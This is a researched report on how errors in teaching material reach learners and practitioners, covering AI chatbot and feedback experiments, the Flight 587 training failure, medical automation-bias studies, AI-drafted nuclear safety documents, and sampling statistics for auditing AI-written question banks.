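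Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice accuracy fell further among women and among people who knew less statistics to begin with. This doesn't mean that the women were worse at spotting errors, because a larger fall in accuracy is not the same as a lower detection rate. The study had only 177 participants, so these differences need replication before anyone designs a course around them.

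The size of the overall effect is also somewhat uncertain. Participants chose what to ask, so those who saw a planted error may have differed from those who did not, perhaps because they found the topic harder. Li and colleagues call the setting quasi-experimental and used statistical methods to estimate cause and effect, but such methods can miss a relevant difference. Participants could also see the chatbot while they answered, so some may have copied a wrong answer without believing it.

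The researchers found that undetected errors damaged participants' self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability). Perhaps participants who followed the chatbot and then got stuck blamed themselves. Li suggested that instructors hold back such chatbots until students know the basics. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) later tested shorter and less confident replies.

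A drop this large could be almost invisible in a real course. If errors affect 4% of the practice problems and accuracy on those problems falls from 63% to 28%, the course average falls by only 1.4 percentage points (0.04 × 35). A teacher who watches the average will probably see nothing unusual, even if most of the class has learned the wrong definition of a p-value.

### Wrong feedback in a maths tutor

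Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. Two of them, Shreya Bhandari and Zachary Pardos, had previously asked ChatGPT to solve algebra and statistics problems, and KQED reported that its methods and answers were wrong about a third of the time. The new experiment tested whether feedback with such errors is worse for learners than no feedback.

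The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve maths problems covering three learning objectives. One group received AI-written feedback that was always correct, another received feedback that contained errors half of the time, a third received feedback that contained errors every time, and the last received no feedback. Learners answered the same two test questions for each lesson before and after the practice, and the learning gain was the difference between the average scores on the two tests.

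The group given correct feedback and the group given feedback that was always wrong both gained significantly more than the group given none, but the group given half-wrong feedback did not. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than learners without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

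It is unclear whether learners found the wrong feedback useful, because two sentences in the published abstract contradict each other. According to one, the always-wrong group rated its feedback as more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs; according to the other, perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. Jennifer Meyer, one of the researchers, later wrote in *Can AI feedback help us learn better?* (2025) that motivation probably declines as errors increase. That fits the second sentence better, but people can find feedback useful and still lose motivation.

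Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and so thought harder about the problems. Some older research makes this plausible. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites evidence that students can understand a topic more deeply by correcting wrong solutions than by studying only correct ones. In such exercises, though, students usually know there is a mistake to find.

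### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Introductory statistics | Mathematics |
| Source of errors | Chatbot replies to learners' questions | Feedback on set problems |
| Comparison group | Learners who met no errors | Learners who got no feedback |
| Measure | Accuracy on practice problems | Gain on identical questions before and after |
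| Result | Much lower accuracy with errors | Higher gain with always-wrong feedback |

Different comparison groups explain part of the conflict. Wrong feedback can be worse than correct feedback but still better than none, because a solution with one bad step may contain several good ones. Li and colleagues measured what learners lose when a source is wrong instead of right. The comparison in Steinbach and colleagues is more relevant to a school choosing between a flawed AI tutor and no tutor.

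The errors were probably also easier to notice in the maths experiment. Learners there rated the wrong feedback as less accurate, whereas most of the statistics learners never reported a planted error. Maths learners can often test an answer themselves, but there is no comparable test for the definition of a p-value. If a hint gives x = 4 as the solution of 2x + 3 = 13, for example, the learner can substitute 4 and see that the result is 11, not 13.

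But if noticing errors makes people think harder, half-wrong feedback should have helped as well. Perhaps learners who get only wrong feedback soon stop relying on it, while those who get a mixture have to judge each piece separately. Or the half-wrong group may have gained nearly as much and narrowly missed statistical significance, since groups averaged only about 63 people. The explanation also doesn't fit neatly with the finding that prior knowledge made no significant difference to how the feedback affected learners' gains, even though those who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback. They may have had less left to learn.

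Familiarity with the test questions can't alone explain why the always-wrong group did better, because the group without feedback also saw them twice. A bigger concern is that two questions per lesson may not detect a specific false belief. For example, a student who had learned the faulty solution of 12/x > 4 would still judge every positive value of x correctly. In the statistics experiment, the planted errors concerned the topics participants were practising, so the problems were much more likely to reveal the harm to learning.

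The statistics learners did badly even though they had a textbook and the internet. They had to decide to use these sources, and people who see nothing wrong with an answer rarely look for another. Tutoring systems often tell learners immediately whether their answer is correct. If the maths platform did so, anyone who followed a wrong hint would have found out that their answer was wrong without first having to suspect the hint.

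The statistics experiment is the better guide to subtle errors. Real AI-written material is mostly correct, so learners have good reason to trust it and little practice at catching its mistakes. People are unlikely to study from a course in which all the feedback is wrong. The maths experiment does show that errors need not harm learners who notice them, and Meyer likewise says that students can still learn if they engage with the feedback and spot its mistakes.

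### How long the belief lasts

Neither experiment shows how long false beliefs last. Li and colleagues measured accuracy while people were still practising, and Steinbach and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research. The multiple-choice experiment with a one-week delay suggests that false facts fade but do not disappear, at least when nobody repeats them. Li, Hsu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people failed to learn from inaccurate feedback and did not start learning as soon as the feedback became accurate.

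A better test would bring learners back after a month, without the chatbot, and give them new problems that someone with the false belief would get wrong in a predictable way. The student from the p-value lesson could get the question about the 1,000 drugs. If she answered "less than 5%", she would have used the error to reach a conclusion the lesson never stated, and deleting the original sentence would not change her answer.

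## How errors in training reach practice in aviation, medicine and other safety-critical work

A student who misunderstands p-values may not need to use them for years. Airline pilots also learn things they may never use, such as how to recover when the aircraft suddenly rolls onto its side. If they do need that lesson, they have seconds to act and can't look it up.

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 took off from New York for Santo Domingo. Soon afterwards the first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder pedals back and forth so forcefully that the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board died, as did five on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the airline's training had contributed to the crash.

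The crash shows how a mistake can get from a classroom into a cockpit, because investigators obtained the handouts, the letters of complaint and a second-by-second record of the flight. It isn't evidence of how often AI makes mistakes, since people wrote that course in the 1990s.

### What the course taught about the rudder

Pilots normally roll an airliner, tipping one wing down, by turning a control wheel that moves panels on the wings. The pedals move the rudder, a hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots use the rudder mostly to line up with the runway in a crosswind and to keep the plane straight after an engine fails.

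The rudder can also roll the aircraft, but only indirectly and after a delay. It swings the nose, which makes the aircraft slip sideways through the air, and the sideslip then tips the wings. Because of the delay, the aircraft can keep rolling one way after the pilot has pushed the opposite pedal.

According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer, American Airlines Flight 587* (2004), American began developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996, after a review of a decade of accidents found that loss of control was the leading cause. The course met a real need, because few airline pilots had any training in recovering from an upset, such as a steep unintended bank.

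The booklet the first officer received in 1997 stated that at higher angles of attack "THE RUDDER becomes the most effective roll control". The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and it is high when an aircraft is close to stalling. The statement is partly true, since the rudder gains power over roll as the angle increases. But Airbus's chief test pilot wrote that year that the control wheel still works down to the stall, and that pilots should not use the rudder as their main way to roll.

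The course also contained sound warnings. In a videotaped class from 1997, the instructor approved of smoothly applying "a little" rudder and pointed out that pilots start a spin by jamming in full rudder. But pilots also heard in class that full rudder could be appropriate in extreme situations. The term "coordinated rudder" was also ambiguous. An Airbus training executive testified that airline pilots would understand it as just enough rudder to prevent sideslip, but the instructor defined it as moving the wheel and the pedal in the same direction.

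### An exercise with the controls switched off

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, listed banks of more than 90° among the upsets that airlines should train for. American Airlines therefore built a simulator exercise that rolled the aircraft past 90°.

Instructors told pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake turbulence, the swirling air an aircraft leaves behind. The simulator then rolled about 10° one way and past 90° the other way. To make sure the simulator rolled that far, the software ignored the pilot's wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50° or ten seconds had passed. Pilots didn't know this, and instructors urged them to react quickly.

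The exercise let pilots practise recovering from an extreme bank, but it greatly exaggerated what a wake can do to an aircraft as large as the Airbus A300. Pilots of similarly large aircraft who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30° or less, and never more than 60°. The exercise also gave a false impression of the controls. A pilot who pushed a pedal to the floor saw nothing happen at first, and could reasonably conclude that large inputs have small effects.

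Repeating the exercise would not have corrected that impression. After the crash, six pilots from the investigation tried it with several recovery methods, from partial wheel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° for every method. When they pushed the pedals fully, the pedals moved between 10° and 19°, although the limit in the real aircraft at that speed was 7.9°. The simulator also couldn't reproduce the sideways forces. A pilot who used far too much rudder would have got much the same result as one who used none, so the exercise would not have exposed the mistake.

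### The people who noticed

Several experts spotted the problem four years before the crash. On 22 May 1997, a technical pilot at American wrote to Airbus that the instructor was teaching pilots to control roll with the rudder in wake turbulence. Five days later, American's managing director of flight operations technical told the chief pilot that he had "grave concerns about some flawed aerodynamic theory" in the course. He called it "exceptionally dangerous" to teach the rudder as the primary means of roll control at high angles of attack. He also warned that the simulator sessions would probably give pilots false confidence.

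The course developer had consulted outside experts. He said that the chief test pilot of the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas "pretty much wrote the book" on the section about aircraft handling. But according to the May memo, the company's chief test pilot had "serious concerns and disagreement" about what the course taught on the rudder.

In August 1997, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the FAA sent American Airlines a joint letter about its pilot training course. They called the course "excellent" but criticised its "excessive emphasis" on the rudder, and recommended that pilots use the wheel fully before the rudder. American's chief pilot replied in October that the airline did not advocate "rudder first" or "rudder only". He pointed to four sections that told pilots to apply rudder smoothly when the aircraft was not responding to the wheel.

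American inserted the word "coordinated" before "rudder" in a line of the booklet that had read "High AOA maneuvering = RUDDER", where AOA stands for angle of attack. It also added a segment about how powerful the rudder is to the end of the videotape, but it kept the simulator exercise.

The first officer had attended the classroom course in March 1997, before these changes, and the airline did not hand out the booklet again at refresher training. Refresher classes used excerpts from the videotapes, though, so he may well have seen the new warning. He also had the simulator training, which conflicted with the correct advice, four times between November 1997 and December 2000.

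### Seven seconds

The first officer had already alarmed a captain with his use of the rudder in 1997, when the Boeing 727 he was flying met a wake. The captain thought the wake needed only a small turn of the wheel, but the first officer responded with rapid, alternating, full pushes on the pedals. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that he was following the course's instructions for using the rudder. The captain advised him to be less aggressive. On a later flight together, the captain found him gentler but still very quick to use the rudder.

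Flight 587 took off behind a Japan Air Lines 747 and flew through its wake twice. The second time, the Airbus was climbing at about 240 knots in a 23° left bank. The NTSB calculated that the wake alone would have rolled it about 10° further, which an ordinary movement of the control wheel could have corrected.

The first officer turned the wheel sharply right and pushed the right pedal. The aircraft swung and rolled right at once, which the simulator had not done. He then pushed left, right, left and right again, and the sideslip grew with the reversals. About seven seconds after the wake hit, the load on the fin reached roughly twice the maximum engineers expect in service, and the fin broke.

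The first officer probably never realised that he was causing the motion. In the training exercise, a small roll one way came before a violent roll the other way, and the real aircraft had just tipped left and lurched right. The captain seems to have blamed the wake too, since he said "hang on to it" and, even after the fin had broken off, "get out of it". According to AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007), the aircraft would have steadied itself if the first officer had stopped at any point before the fin failed.

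### The course or the rudder

The aircraft's design made the mistake easier to make. At 240 knots, the A300-600's pedals reached their stops after about 30% of the distance they moved when a pilot tested them on the ground. The first officer may therefore have believed he was using about a third of the available rudder when he was using all of it. The pedals also took less force to move than those of any other airliner the NTSB compared, and American had not taught its pilots that pedal travel decreased as speed increased.

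Airbus and American each blamed the other, and both had obvious reasons to do so. Learmount and Warwick reported in Flight International, before the investigation ended, that Airbus said American's course encouraged dangerously heavy use of the rudder. Airbus also noted that all four reported cases of high sideways loads on the A300-600 had happened at American. American replied that studies commissioned by the NTSB showed its training was irrelevant to the accident. The reporters thought the studies showed that the rudder design was mostly to blame.

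The NTSB found that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal inputs caused the loads that broke the fin, and that the rudder system and elements of the course were contributing factors. According to a footnote in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), the staff draft had listed training before the rudder system, but the board reversed the order on the vice chairman's proposal, with two members voting against the change.

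The best evidence that the course mattered is the first officer's own explanation on the 727, though investigators had only the captain's recollection of it. But many pilots took the same course without breaking a tail fin. The NTSB found that the first officer tended to overreact to wakes, and it wrote only that the simulator exercise "could have" given him an exaggerated view of the danger. Perhaps either a different pilot or a better course would have prevented the accident.

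### A missing condition in the pilot's handbook

The crash exposed another mistake, which had spread well beyond one airline. Every airliner has a "design maneuvering speed". Engineers define this as the speed below which the aircraft can withstand one full movement of one control, starting from steady flight and followed by a return to steady flight. The definition doesn't cover repeated full movements or full movements of two controls at once.

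The FAA's *Pilot's Handbook of Aeronautical Knowledge* left those conditions out, stating that "any combination of flight control usage" should not overload an aircraft below manoeuvring speed. American Airlines Flight 587 was below its manoeuvring speed when the fin broke. A manager at the airline told investigators that most of its pilots thought alternating full rudder was safe below that speed, and the NTSB concluded that such misunderstandings were widespread.

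Ivey's presentation to the board, *Operational Factors*, listed the related false belief that the system limiting rudder movement would protect the structure from anything the pilot did. The handbook may not have caused either belief, since an FAA regulation was easy to misread in a similar way. But experts tend to fill in omissions like the handbook's without noticing.

Airbus's operating manual contained a simpler error: it gave 310 knots, instead of 390, as the speed at which rudder movement falls to 3.5°. American's manual also gave 310. The mistake is unlikely to have mattered on a flight at 240 knots, but it would have been hard to catch, because a careful reviewer who compared the airline's manual with the manufacturer's would have found the same figure in both.

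### Wrong advice to doctors

Because it would be unethical to teach doctors something false to see how their patients fare, researchers can instead give doctors wrong advice on test cases. This lets them measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that it involved 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which about 70% did. One group was offered error-free suggestions, while the other was offered suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. Those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly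 lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they had studied ChatGPT's weaknesses and did not have to use it.

Like the statistics chatbot experiment, the trial did not test whether people would have done better with no chatbot at all.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, so explaining the advice does not seem to solve the problem.

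Some of the largest effects come from mammography. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions for the first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct with a right suggestion | Ratings correct with a wrong suggestion |
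|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. A hospital would presumably not keep a product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, so the study is a better guide to how people respond to errors than to how often they would see them.

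*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI.

When the AI is usually right, the harm can be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which readers diagnosed lung samples both with and without AI. Across 5,264 readings with AI, 477 diagnoses were right that had been wrong without it, and 32 were wrong that had been right without it. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, and in 93 of those the reader gave the same wrong diagnosis. The same reader was also wrong without AI in 81 of the 93, and right without it in the other 12.

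The number is low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. Readers rejected its wrong prediction in the other 27 readings. Even if they would have been right without AI in all 27, they gave up a right answer in 12 of 39 cases, or 31%.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with citations and let them change their own answers. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians abandoned the right answer 17 times, or 35%.

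Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible. Still, a list of references under an AI-written lesson could make a subtle error more convincing to the experts reviewing it.

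Less experienced doctors may benefit most from AI suggestions and also be harmed most by biased ones. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced doctors but not by specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

### Advice at the bedside and lessons beforehand

All these studies tested advice that was on the screen during the decision, whereas training affects decisions made later. If a chatbot gives a doctor the wrong drug dose for one child, the mistake affects that child, and the doctor can see where the number came from. But if a course taught her the wrong formula for children's doses, she may apply it to every child she treats, long after she has forgotten where she learned it.

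Wrong teaching also weakens the main defence against AI errors in the trials, which was already knowing the right answer. The dermatologists who started with the right answer kept it about two-thirds of the time when the AI was wrong. A doctor who has learned the wrong formula doesn't start with the right answer, and she may reject a correct suggestion because it conflicts with what she was taught.

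On the other hand, there are usually more chances to catch a false lesson before it affects a patient than there are in the trials, which give a trainee only a few minutes. After a course, she reads other books, watches colleagues and works under supervision, and a pharmacist may query her prescription. The trials' percentages therefore don't show how often a false lesson would lead to a wrong treatment, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

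There is even less evidence about students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited. The studies of AI-written medical questions evaluated the questions but did not follow anyone who learned from them. Nobody appears to have published a trial that traces an error from an AI-written lesson to patient care.

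### How these fields control what they teach

Safety-critical fields check training against the job and people's performance, rather than relying on an expert to read each page. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for reactor operators describe a "systems approach to training". The plant analyses the job, derives learning objectives from it, and designs the training around them. It then tests trainees against those objectives and revises the training based on how people perform at work.

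Checking a machine-written lesson against a job analysis protects well against irrelevant material, but a subtle error can pass through. If the lesson described a pump that the plant does not have, it would match no task in the analysis, and someone would probably remove it. A lesson that described the right pump but gave the wrong pressure limit would still match its task. In a test based on that lesson, trainees would then gain marks for remembering the wrong limit.

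Watching people at work could reveal the mistake, but only if the situation arises and somebody connects the mistake to the training. On the 727 flight in 1997, the captain saw the error, asked about it and learned that the pilot attributed it to the course, but he treated it as one pilot's bad habit. A good reporting system would also have prompted the airline to ask whether other pilots had learned the same thing.

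Airlines also need the regulator's approval for their training programmes. The FAA first grants initial approval, which allows the airline to start teaching the programme. It then evaluates how well the training works before granting final approval, and it can demand changes later. Most school material gets less testing with real learners than this.

FAA approval was a weak check on the training involved in the Flight 587 accident. The FAA inspector assigned to American Airlines approved its revised training manual in August 1995, the year before the airline started developing the course. The airline's letter to him mentioned recoveries from banks of 90° or more, but he could not have learned from it that the simulator would later not respond to the controls. The FAA had no published standards for upset training, so inspectors approved such programmes "without the benefit of broader guidance"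 from the agency's training experts, as the NTSB put it. Other airlines' courses had similar shortcomings.

American revised its training more thoroughly after the accident. Its instructors now put the simulator into a steep bank, freeze it and discuss the situation before the pilot takes over, and they no longer blame the bank on a heavy jet. In early 2003 the airline also gave every A300 pilot classroom training on the rudder system. The NTSB suggested that simple computer displays might sometimes be better than a full simulator for teaching upset awareness, because there is less in them that could mislead pilots.

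Even then, the experts disagreed. American's and Airbus's manuals had both told pilots to make alternating sideslips if a wheel failed to lock down, to try to force it into place. In March 2002, Airbus kept that instruction but added that pilots should apply the rudder slowly and let the aircraft settle before reversing. American withdrew the instruction that July. A model trained on both manuals could draw on either version.

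The NTSB uses the term "negative training" for training that leaves people performing worse than they would have with none. Identifying it requires a comparison with untrained people, which airlines could not easily make for a rare emergency. They had to judge the course by its content and by how pilots performed in a simulator that was itself part of the problem.

### AI-written material so far

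The US Navy is already using generative AI to produce a course in basic electronics and electricity. Norman and Lacy (2025) report in *Policy Considerations for Mitigating Risks Associated with Developing Training Using Generative AI* that the Navy's tools retrieve passages from approved documents so that the model does not have to rely on memory. They recommend that organisations map AI-written content to the results of a task analysis and have subject experts sign off on it, with a second expert for safety-critical material.

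Norman and Lacy, who work for a company that makes such a tool, warn that undetected errors become more likely if an organisation adopts AI to save time and then cuts its experts' involvement. Because experts may be scarce, they suggest reserving experts' time for critical content and having experienced course designers check the rest. This works only if someone can tell which content is critical. In an electronics course, a sentence about switching off the power before a repair might look routine to a designer, but an electrician would want it to add that a capacitor can hold a dangerous charge afterwards.

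The paper makes sensible recommendations but doesn't show whether they work. It gives no error rate for the Navy course and no results for the sailors who took it.

In *Evaluating the Role of AI in Aviation Assessment*, a practitioner describes an aviation maintenance exam department that used language models to write large numbers of questions. The questions looked promising, but after the department began using them, staff found invented content and references to figures that did not exist. Experts spent more time fixing the questions than the tool had saved. This is one person's recollection, without any counts, and the missing figures it describes are easier to notice than a wrong torque value would be.

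The nuclear example is better documented, although it concerns a safety document rather than a lesson. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers gave engineering documents to a Microsoft tool running GPT-4o and used it to draft one chapter of the safety analysis for a facility that will test small reactors.

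The design limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure. The tool gave the limit as 10,500. A building that leaked 8,000 would pass a test based on the tool's figure despite exceeding the real limit. An experienced nuclear engineer who had not seen the design document might well accept the sentence, because nothing in it looks odd.

Expert reviewers found other errors recognisable from general knowledge. The chapter mentioned emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, and it gave a power of 600 megawatts for a facility designed to host no more than 20. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, given the same prompt for one section, both stated the leak limit correctly. However, OpenAI's model omitted the reactor protection system, an error that a reviewer who checked only the statements on the page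 would have missed.

The reviewers estimated that the draft would halve the time needed to write the document, but nobody timed them. Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was qualitative, and they did not count the errors or measure what share the experts caught. If checking every number against its source takes longer than the reviewers expected, the draft will save less time. If they skip those checks, an error like the 10,500 limit could remain in the document, and a trainer who later used it to write a lesson would unknowingly copy the error.

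None of these accounts shows whether people trained on AI-written material perform better or worse at work, and none links such material to an accident. Such a link would be hard to establish. The investigators of Flight 587 could read the 1997 booklet because American had printed and dated it, and they could question the captain who had developed the course. After an accident involving personalised material, investigators with no record of what the trainee had read would have to rely on the trainee's memory of the lesson, if the trainee had survived. Norman and Lacy recommend that organisations keep every prompt and output, along with the date and the model version.

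## How many items to review: sampling and what it can show

Suppose a publisher has used a model to write a bank of 10,000 questions for trainee nurses. At two minutes per question, an expert would need about 333 hours to read them all, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. A random audit is faster. The expert reviews questions chosen by chance, and the publisher uses the results to estimate the error rate of the whole bank. The first 300 questions in the file would not be a random sample, and they might all come from the same chapter.

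### Finding at least one error

The smallest useful audit is one that would probably turn up an error if the bank had a problem. If a share p of the questions is wrong, one randomly chosen question is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, that probability has to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

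At an error rate of 1%, n is about 300 questions, and at 0.1% it is about 3,000, so finding an error that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much reading.

The formula assumes an infinitely large question bank. In a bank of 10,000 with 10 wrong questions, reviewing about 2,600 would be enough, because the expert never reads the same question twice. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact calculation, which accounts for the bank's size, because the formula is safe only when the sample is less than about a tenth of the bank.

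Finding an error is much easier than estimating how many there are. If the expert finds exactly one in 300 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from below 0.01% to about 1.8%, so the bank could contain anywhere from one wrong question to about 180. If she finds three, the range is about 20 to 290. If the bank had 100 wrong questions, correcting those three would still leave 97.

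Klie and colleagues studied the labels that people attach to data for training AI, and found that most projects chose their sample sizes without justification. For a set of 24,799 labelled texts, they calculated how many an inspector would have to read to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. The answer was 992 texts if the true rate were 1%, and 1,993 if it were 3%.

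### What a clean sample allows

Now suppose the expert reads 300 questions and finds nothing wrong. The same equation, solved for p, gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero. For the publisher, 3/300 is 1%, so a bank with 100 wrong questions would still produce a clean sample about one time in twenty.

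The usual textbook method estimates the uncertainty as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of items sampled. When the sample contains no errors, the result is zero, which would mean that checking 300 questions had proved the other 9,700 correct. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such methods for samples of fewer than a few hundred.

The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as the estimate. Suppose an expert reads 50 questions from supplier A and finds no errors, and reads 1,000 from supplier B and finds ten. The upper limits are about 6% for A and 1.7% for B. A's is higher because the expert read fewer of its questions. A school that compared only these limits would choose B, even though all the errors the expert found were in B's questions.

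*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to combine a clean sample with what is already known. Suppose the publisher's earlier banks had 3 wrong questions per 1,000, and the publisher weights that record as 1,000 questions. Adding the 300 clean questions from the new sample brings the estimate to 3 in 1,300, or about 23 wrong questions in the bank. The result depends heavily on whether the earlier banks are a fair guide, and they may not be if the publisher has since changed models.

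Earlier results can also make a clean sample suspicious. If previous banks had an error rate of 4%, a sample of 300 questions from an equally bad bank would contain no errors only about five times in a million. The new model may be far better, but the expert may also be missing errors.

### When the reviewer misses errors

Suppose the expert has a detection rate of 60%. She records an error only if the question is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability 0.6p. The limit for a clean sample of 300 is therefore:

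p ≈ 3 / (0.6 × 300) ≈ 1.7%

The bank could now contain about 167 wrong questions instead of 100. She would have to read 500 questions to get the limit back to 1%.

Reading more questions makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't make her better at spotting errors. If 100 questions were wrong and she read the entire bank, she would still miss about 40. The estimate also assumes she has the same 60% chance of catching every kind of error. If she catches every wrong calculation but never recognises outdated guidance, a clean sample of any size puts no limit on how much outdated guidance the bank contains.

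False alarms need a correction too. If d is the detection rate and a is the rate of false alarms among correct items, then the share of all items that the reviewer flags is f = dp + a(1 − p), which rearranges to:

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade other models, but it works equally well for human reviewers. The reviewer in the first section flagged 7.8% of 1,000 questions, catching 75% of those with errors and wrongly flagging 5% of the correct ones. The formula gives (7.8 − 5) / (75 − 5), or 4%, which was the true error rate.

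The correction is much less reliable for a poor reviewer. If she flags 30% of wrong questions and 20% of correct ones, the correction divides by only 0.1, so one extra flag per hundred questions raises the estimate by ten percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability for weak AI judges.

The publisher also has to know the expert's detection rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures an AI judge against human judgement and treats the human judgement as the truth, but with subtle errors the publisher is unsure of the human's judgement. The publisher can instead plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, and remove them before release. If the expert caught 24 out of 40, her detection rate would probably be between 43% and 75%, and the limit for her clean sample could be from 1.3% to 2.3%.

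Software can make the estimate from a small expert sample more precise. Suppose the expert finds errors in 1% of her 300 questions, and a program flags 5% of those 300 but 6% of the whole bank. Her sample was probably a little better than the rest, so the publisher should adjust the 1% upwards. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that multiplies the difference of one percentage point by a weight, which is larger if the program's flags closely match real errors, and adds the result to the expert's figure. With a weight of 0.2, the estimate becomes 1.2%. The program can be too strict or too lenient without distorting the result, provided it is equally so inside and outside the sample.

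### Acceptance sampling

A publisher may not need an estimate if it only has to decide whether to release the bank. Factories have long faced this decision. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, the US military first used acceptance sampling on bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have used them all up and testing none could have been disastrous in battle.

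The simplest plan sets a sample size, n, and the largest number of errors the inspector will tolerate in the sample, c. If the sample contains more than c errors, the whole batch fails. The producer's risk is the chance that a good batch fails, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a bad batch passes. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values of 1% to 20% for both.

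Suppose the publisher would be content with an error rate of 0.5% and considers 2% unacceptable. It could have the expert read 465 questions and release the bank if she finds no more than five errors. Treating the bank as very large, the chances of release are:

| True error rate | Wrong questions in the bank | Released if the expert catches every error | Released if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
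| 0.5% | 50 | 97% | over 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 68% | 94% |
| 2% | 200 | 10% | 51% |
| 3% | 300 | under 1% | 16% |

With a perfect reviewer, an acceptable question bank has a 3% chance of failing and an unacceptable one has a 10% chance of passing. If the reviewer detects only 60% of errors, the unacceptable bank passes about half the time. The publisher could compensate by reading more questions or tolerating fewer errors, but only if it knew the detection rate.

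A sampling plan can also be weak by design. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan in which inspectors check 52 items from a lot of 10,000 and accept the lot if three or fewer are defective. Under this plan, a lot with 3% defective items has a 93% chance of being accepted. A publisher could therefore release a bank of 10,000 questions, 300 of them wrong, and truthfully advertise that it had passed statistical quality control.

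NIST also calculates what happens if inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. The average share of items still defective after inspection peaks at 3.7%, when 6% of incoming items are defective. It falls when incoming lots are worse, because inspectors reject and clean most of them. This assumes that inspectors find and replace every defective item in a rejected lot, but the expert who catches 60% of errors would leave 40% in the banks she cleaned.

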